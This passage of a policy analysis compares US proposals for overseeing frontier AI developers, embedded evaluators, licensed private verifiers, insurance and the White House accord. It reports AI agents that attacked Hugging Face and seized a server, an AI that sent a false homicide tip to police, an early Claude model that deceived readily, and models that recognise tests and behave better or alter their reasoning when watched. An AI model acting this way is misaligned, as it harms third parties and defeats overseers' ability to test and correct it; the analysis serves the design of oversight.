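- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
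- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a government licence, which may see its unredacted records at any time.

The spending tests resemble the Carnegie proposal, but they apply only to a company that has crossed the compute threshold. Alder, the invented developer that spends heavily but trains only models below that threshold, would have no duties. The regulator can raise the threshold but not lower it, although most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below it. The bill could therefore cover fewer frontier models as training methods improve.

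The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is lenient. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes, even though most of the people harmed may get little of the benefit. The verifier would also have to estimate the probability of harm, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

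The bill would give the commerce secretary broader power to stop a model than the Commission has. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". For that risk, the bill uses the state laws' figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The secretary would have to give reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and doing so wilfully would be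 a crime.

These rules address most of the complaints about the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June. They would also become the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. The Commerce Department might then be unable to use export letters for this purpose, though its lawyers would probably argue that keeping technology from foreign spies is a separate ground for restricting a model.

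The July text would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan has since rewritten it. According to her summary of 19 November, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the new version keeps state laws that protect people better than the federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also adds disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, but that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it still has no binding federal safety standards.

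### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on private verification organizations to test models. A developer that failed to get approval could normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress ruled this out, as it did for export controls. But a requirement tied to release would not by itself affect models that a company uses only internally.

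The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would start oversight earlier. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists due process for the companies, civil penalties for violations and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

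The draft would also let the federal testing center require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. No other bill tries to control the pace of development directly. The law would apply to every large American developer, so no company would have to slow down alone, which was the obstacle in the game between firms A and B. It is less clear how to measure a rate of growth in capabilities. A limit on computing power would be much easier to check, but developers could still speed up by finding better methods.

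The commerce secretary would get the emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If the new Congress passed it on its first day in January 2027, government evaluators would arrive in July 2028.

It will probably not pass that quickly. Bills that have not become law when a Congress ends must start again in the next one. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass a bill in the House but four short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Trump could also veto a bill, and he has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

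### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, on the same scale as in FRONTIER.

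The procedure is weaker than FRONTIER's. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that officials would have to prove the imminent risk to a court before they could block anything. The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Hashim has a point about stopping models, since the Commerce Department didn't need a judge's approval to take Fable 5 offline.

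Anthropic replied that the draft contained proposals it had argued for openly since June. It admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. On 30 November Dario Amodei outlined a much stricter law, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. It would require companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and might make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. He still opposes the permanent ban on superintelligent AI that critics in Congress want.

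Anthropic therefore proposed two quite different laws within about six weeks. It made both proposals voluntarily, and it has a great deal of money at stake. Legislators would be sensible to judge the texts without asking which one shows what the company really wants.

### A blueprint modelled on bank supervision

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers a more detailed plan. The plan would cover any developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

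Each developer would publish a safety framework covering weapons, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks and could never weaken those standards. If such a rule had been in force and the standards had included Anthropic's promise to pause, Anthropic could not have dropped the promise in February 2026. It would also have had less reason to drop it, because its competitors would have had to make the same promise.

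Government examiners would check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI bases this idea on the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams of supervisors for the largest banks. The examiners would test models and also inspect the company's practices, because each method can reveal what the other misses. For example, a test may show that a model passed a danger threshold and nobody at the company reacted, while an inspection may show that the company never ran the test.

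Developers would also report to the government on how far they have automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of a major change. ARI wants figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of that work's results that people review. If a company's agents write 10,000 code changes in a week and its engineers review 200, the review rate is 2 per cent. If the agents' output then doubles and the number of reviews stays the same, the rate falls to 1 per cent. Officials could see human oversight weakening without having to decide how intelligent the agents are.

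In an emergency, a senior official could immediately stop a model's development, internal use or release, or recall it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic received the June letter on a Friday afternoon, so under this rule the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by the following Monday to keep it in force.

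| Proposal | Who examines the developer | Routine check | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | Private verifiers with a licence | Yearly audit; continuing assessment of the largest developers | Order lasts 45 days, then 90; the developer can appeal |
| MONITOR | Private verifiers | Approval before release | Government can refuse approval |
| SAFE AI, draft | Government staff inside the company | Tests before internal or external deployment | Commerce secretary can block release or order an emergency halt |
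| Anthropic's October draft | Private evaluators on a register | Periodic evaluation | Government must first persuade a court |
| ARI | Government staff, perhaps with private verifiers later | Continuous examination | Order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |

The emergency schemes differ mainly in what happens before anyone goes to court. Under FRONTIER, the model stays off and the developer has to go to court. Under ARI's plan, it stays off for three days and then the government has to go to court, while under Anthropic's draft it stays on. Courts can be slow, as Florida's motion against OpenAI shows, so this difference could easily decide whether an order arrives in time. ARI's version seems the best compromise, because officials can act within hours but cannot avoid having a judge review a weak case.

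### What the proposals would have done about Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for any of these schemes because it arose from OpenAI's own training and testing. MONITOR's approval requirement would not have applied to the internal model that did most of the damage.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. OpenAI might have had to file a report in May, but only if the staff who noticed the traffic had recognized it as a loss of control, which they did not. The bill's emergency power would probably not have helped either, because the agents never threatened anything close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have given a worried employee little help. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes it for giving whistleblowers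 no way to report violations.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful system. But Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack met neither condition, so the bill would not have applied to it.

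SAFE and ARI's blueprint would have done better, because government staff would have been working inside OpenAI. Those staff might not have understood the stray traffic any sooner than the engineers did, but they would have had no test schedule to keep. On 5 July, someone would have had to explain to them why agents had seized control of a server and why the tests should resume two days later.

### Staff, access and speed

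A regulator can overrule a developer sensibly only if it can form its own opinion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that federal control over releases would be only as strong as the testing center's capacity. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the July bill devotes only a single line, in its definitions, to establishing the official who would run the whole system.

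A rough calculation suggests that money is a smaller problem than staffing. Suppose five developers each produce six important models a year, and examiners check every model for the five risks on ARI's list. That makes 150 examinations. If each one takes two people four weeks, the total is 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 full-time examiners. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost a little over $10 million, which is the center's entire budget before it pays for any computing. But the longer draft from which FRONTIER came would have authorized $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Congress could easily afford this. It would be harder to find 26 good enough examiners who would rather work for the government than for a laboratory, especially after the White House pushed out Collin Burns.

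The best evidence that a government can judge for itself comes from Britain. Its AI Security Institute, which has a far larger budget than the American center, reached a much less reassuring view of GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI had. But the institute published its findings some weeks after the model's release and had no power to act on them. The American specialists also formed their own opinion of Fable 5's safeguards, but they agreed with Anthropic.

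Even a regulator with perfect access may be unable to tell whether a system is safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, argues that nobody can yet say when testing has been thorough enough to call a system safe. Models may also behave differently when people are watching. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that during OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Astra began to recognize that researchers were studying it and changed its written explanations to suit them. These problems make regulation harder, but they also weaken the claim that the firm is the best-informed decision-maker, because the firm relies on much the same tests.

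A law that requires officials to review models must say what happens when they miss a deadline. Under a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. If the agency didn't finish in time, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that cutting the agency's staff would weaken the law without changing its text.

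### The risk of capture

Regulators may come to serve the companies they supervise, which economists call capture. Developers have the expertise, hire the regulator's staff and can afford to lobby. They also have a stake in which rules are adopted. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many people at the laboratories sincerely hold their views on safety, but that their companies also face cheaper open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese. A strict law could hurt those competitors more than it hurts the laboratories.

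ARI's blueprint has several protections against capture. Government examiners would rotate, and rules would restrict moves between the regulator and the companies. If private verifiers joined later, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, with a limit on how much a verifier could earn from any one developer. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine each risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. If one went easy on its client, the difference between their results could reveal it. Anthropic's draft has much weaker protections against capture because it lets developers pay their evaluators directly.

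None of this protects a regulator from its political superiors. All three proposals in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose enforcement record is not reassuring. Lau and colleagues recount that the department's agents spent months investigating a major customer of the chip maker Nvidia for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the department handed the case to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the order of events does not prove that anyone gave in to pressure. But the president can fire the commerce secretary at will, so a company with influence at the White House may not need to capture the examiners. An independent commission would be safer from this kind of pressure, though presidents have found ways to control those too.

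### What it means to put the duties on the developer

Under all of these schemes, officials would give their main orders to the developer. The Commission would tell a provider to recall its model, and the commerce secretary would tell a company to suspend its training. ARI's examiners would go to the developer's offices and read its records. None of the proposals gives officials a way to switch off a model themselves. The EU also places duties on deployers, but these concern particular uses and would not stop a training run.

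The people behind these schemes accept the address claim but not the priority claim, and they plainly distrust the companies. Jacobs introduced the SAFE outline by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". In a coalition letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups ask for government-set standards on the grounds that companies have broken the public's trust.

Some schemes depend on the firm more than others, however. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus around safety frameworks that developers write and publish themselves. If a law mostly enforces a company's own promises, the company's leaders decide how strict the law is, so it matters a great deal who they are. Who leads the company matters less under SAFE or ARI's blueprint, where the government writes the standards and its own staff check compliance. Good leaders would still help, for instance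 by telling an examiner about a problem she had not thought to ask about.

Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to change who controls AI companies. Her National AI Charter Act, which is still only a framework, would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate and to renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that each company would have a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate on its board, and an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. The three directors could ask difficult questions, but on a board of seven the other four could outvote them. The framework would also require federal approval before a company releases a high-risk system.

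## Auditors and evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in private evaluators while Congress considers whether to put government examiners inside AI companies. These evaluators can study models that the public never uses, at stages when regulators and courts know almost nothing about them, but so far no evaluator can order a company to stop.

### What outside testers do and who pays them

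Most outside testing happens shortly before a release. The developer gives a specialist group access to a nearly finished model, and the group spends a few days or weeks trying to make it misbehave. The developer then publishes a summary.

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, has also been able to check for risks before an attack. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the reasoning those models write out as they work. METR asked whether AI agents inside a company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control over the report.

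METR, an outside reviewer, judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR could publish this criticism but could not make Anthropic produce better evidence.

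Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Perhaps the closest an outsider has come to a veto was in 2025, when the testing group Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic took the advice seriously, changed the model and released a later version, but the decision was still Anthropic's to make.

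Anthropic will pay directly for the work of its first named embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, while the nonprofits it has approached would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. Accenture fails that test, however honest its staff are, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025.

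### The promise of employee-level access

In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted the evaluators to verify that a company follows its own safety practices, to report incidents, and to help assess the training process as well as finished models.

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can demand redactions in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a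 redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic's staff may also talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These conversations may be worth more than access to files, because an auditor needs people who can tell her which files matter. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none.

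OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's arrangements, using CNA's report and the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
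| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing about internal-only models |
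| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment shows what good access can achieve. Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that hard tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, Apollo gets unreleased models, snapshots from training, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. But it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

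Thezvi welcomes the four projects but says they do not fulfill Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their daily work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed earlier in the autumn also see the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

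### Why an evaluator is not a bank supervisor

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that the comparison omits the independence and powers that make bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor whose decisions it dislikes. The supervisor's powers are also known in advance and escalate from questions to warnings to orders, which can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital. An embedded evaluator has only a place inside the company and perhaps the right to publish.

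The objection about money applies more to Accenture than to METR, which took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face attack. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, which Anthropic granted voluntarily. The lack of escalating sanctions is harder to answer. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing its findings, but publication is useful only if someone else then acts.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would use a contract to make the evaluator a supervisor. Participating laboratories would all pay into a fund run by an independent body. A supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a deadline at each step. She could stop a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents operate outside a test environment, and the company could not dismiss her. They admit that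 a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a laboratory that faces an expensive stop can withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They therefore want a law to follow the contract.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also give a counterexample to their own model. The Swiss regulator FINMA had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger powers, but they conclude that supervisors must be willing to use the powers they have. An AI supervisor might hesitate for similar reasons, since a stop could disrupt thousands of customers and wipe out much of a company's value. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act.

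Another problem, Chiodo says, is that embedded auditors who get a badge and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticize people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Bank supervision has the same weakness, and rotating examiners helps, but few people are qualified to rotate through AI laboratories.

Security specialists disagreed about what METR's team could achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the news the best he had seen all week, because companies rarely give outsiders such access by choice. Both can be right, since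 six people with access can find problems that a much larger team without it would miss, but if they report no problems in the rest of the company, that is weak evidence that none exist there.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Several scholars would give private evaluators official powers instead of relying on a company's invitation. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes "regulatory markets", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They would work like this:

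1. The government decides what outcome it wants. For example, a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each developer has to hire one of them and meet its technical requirements.
4. The government keeps checking the private regulators and suspends or removes the licence of any that fail.

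Hadfield favours private regulators because the science of testing AI barely exists, and companies competing for customers can raise more money and hire more experts to develop it than a government office can. She accepts that these regulators will be tempted to go easy on their clients, but points out that a firm that loses its licence loses all its business. She thinks they are probably no easier to capture than public officials, who face lobbying and may later want jobs in the industry.

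The argument is persuasive for harms that happen often. A government can count crashes by self-driving cars and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients crash too much. For catastrophes that have not yet happened, it would have to judge a private regulator's methods directly, and Hadfield proposed the scheme partly because governments find that hard. The market would also be tiny. If five developers share three private regulators, a regulator may have only two clients, and losing one could halve its income.

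Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating large developers, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer could choose to have a government-authorized private body certify that it takes more care than the law normally requires. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it for damages. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants several private bodies to try different approaches. These bodies could also pass safety information between competing developers, who might breach antitrust law by sharing it directly.

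Protection from lawsuits over misuse gives a company that worries about them a reason to seek certification, but a company that expects to win them can stay out. The protection would not help OpenAI in a case like Hugging Face's, because no customer misused anything. It would also weaken one reason companies now have to be careful, so the certification requirements would have to be strict enough to make up for that.

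Legislators have taken up parts of these ideas under the name "independent verification organizations", the private bodies that the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the research group Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), follows their progress. California's SB 813, a bill based on legal protection for certified developers, failed this session. Connecticut passed a law this spring that sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

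### Compulsory insurance

LawAI objects that under all these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. A strict verifier might therefore lose clients to a lenient one. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron and signed its accounts before both firms collapsed. In Hadfield's scheme, the threat of losing its licence is meant to keep a verifier strict, but this works only if the government notices that the verifier has become lenient.

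LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a financial reason to inspect carefully. It can charge a careless developer more, and if the law forbids operating without insurance, a developer that every insurer refuses to cover would have to stop. Insurers would then have more power over developers than METR has.

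But an insurer's assets are limited, just as a developer's are. Suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover for a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The table shows what happens if a $1 billion safeguard would halve that risk.

| | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
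| Everyone together | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |

The safeguard's benefit to society is fifty times its price, but the insurer would cut the premium by at most about $100 million for it, so the developer would have little financial reason to buy it. For an accident costing less than $20 billion, the insurer would bear the whole loss and this problem would not arise.

Insurers also base their prices on past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. If several developers use similar training methods, their models may fail in the same way at the same time, so an insurer could not rely on one company's premiums to pay for another's accident.

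American nuclear power offers a partial model. Under a law first passed in 1957, each operator buys private insurance, all the operators share the next layer of costs, and Congress has to deal with losses beyond roughly $16 billion. The insurers inspect the plants, which supports LawAI's argument. But the government did not leave the worst accidents to the insurers, and federal inspectors also work in the plants.

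### The White House accord and the companies' own regulator

The Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's and Amazon's representatives attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory promised four layers of control:

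- technical controls that monitor models during training and deployment and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

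Supporters can reply that the accord covers training, which the state laws barely address, and binds every large American laboratory to the same minimum. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a post in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a significant positive step". The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they have since promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

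The promise may also have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor checked its controls, the commission could treat the statement as deceptive. It would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an independent auditor and ignored her.

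Under the accord, the effect of an audit depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors on the committee. At Anthropic, the trust elects most directors, and at OpenAI the nonprofit does. The same critical report could therefore lead to very different results at the three companies. This supports the claim that control over the firm comes first, but only as long as the government gives auditors no powers of their own.

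The companies have also been working on a body to regulate themselves. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American securities dealers regulate themselves. By 20 October, all six signatories of the accord were working on different versions of self-regulation (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

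In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that companies should set voluntary standards together while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Permanent evaluators, he says, would let others verify compliance. His proposal has some historical support. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that before the United States had a central bank or public supervision of banks, New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house. It examined members when rumours spread, published its findings and expelled those that failed.

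In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei wants to help set the pace of a race that his own company, Anthropic, is winning. A company in that position might sincerely favour rules that also protect its lead.

FINRA is also stronger than a club of AI companies would be. Hadfield explains that FINRA can fine dealers or expel them from the market, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve its rules. Expulsion was a serious penalty for the New York banks because they needed their clearing house to settle payments with one another. A laboratory expelled from a voluntary standards authority could keep training and selling models unless customers, suppliers or the law required membership.

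The government has not left all oversight to the companies. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interfered with government websites. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, calling this "not optional", VandeHei and Allen report. Officials had endorsed a voluntary system only weeks earlier.

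### Models that recognize a test

Even an independent auditor with full access may get a false result if the model recognizes her tests and behaves better in them. The model could do this without intending to deceive her, if training rewarded caution in situations that look like tests.

Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as the likelier test 83 per cent of the time. People scored 0.92. Models have become far more capable since the study.

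Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they seemed to be working for. The effects on behaviour were small on average, but models were more cautious with people they took for employees of AI laboratories. Embedded evaluators work on company equipment with employee-like access, so a model might easily take them for employees. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to notice.

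A model's ability to recognize tests can make an audit much less informative. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of real tasks, and an auditor runs 300 realistic tests. If the model never recognizes a test, the chance that she sees no dangerous behaviour is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves safely in all of those, its failure rate in testing falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance that she sees no dangerous behaviour rises to 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent. She would need about 3,000 tests to bring that chance back to 5 per cent. A clean result from 300 tests would therefore be very weak evidence of safety, but she could not tell this without knowing how often the model had recognized the tests.

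Chiodo would sample what models do when they do not detect that they are being observed. Apollo will do something similar at OpenAI by examining records of internal use. Steinhardt warns that sampling finds only problems that have already occurred, so auditors still have to build tests to anticipate new ones.

Evaluation is also slow. METR's review of Anthropic's February report applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic already had the far more capable Mythos Preview. In mid-October SecureBio was still reviewing a chapter of an August report. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings that a company carries into its next model. They want each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long an independent team takes to check it.

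The delay can grow quickly. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months, and one team needs three months to review each. The team finishes the first review three months after that model is ready. The sixth model has to wait for the five before it, so the team finishes its review eight months after it is ready, by which time the company has built four more. A second team would stop the delay from growing, but each review would still take three months, and the company would have to wait that long to avoid using a model before its review is complete.

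### When an audit can stop something

An audit is a gate if the auditor can order a halt or if the company needs her approval to take the next step. Otherwise it informs someone else, who may or may not have that power. Audit arrangements differ mainly in what happens when the company rejects the auditor's advice.

| Arrangement | If the company goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR can publish its findings |
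| White House accord | The company's own board committee decides what to do |
| Ball's certification | The developer can lose its protection from some lawsuits |
| Hadfield's regulatory market | The developer loses its good standing and faces penalties |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer can raise the price or refuse cover |
| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | The supervisor can order a stop |

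In the small model of the ranking problem, embedded evaluators raise *d*, how much outsiders can see, but do not by themselves raise *c*, the outsiders' chance of stopping what they see. When *c* is 0.8, raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the risk by more than half. When *c* is only 0.1, the same increase lowers the risk from 0.198 to 0.184. Better auditors therefore reduce risk most where a regulator, a court or a willing board can act on what they find.

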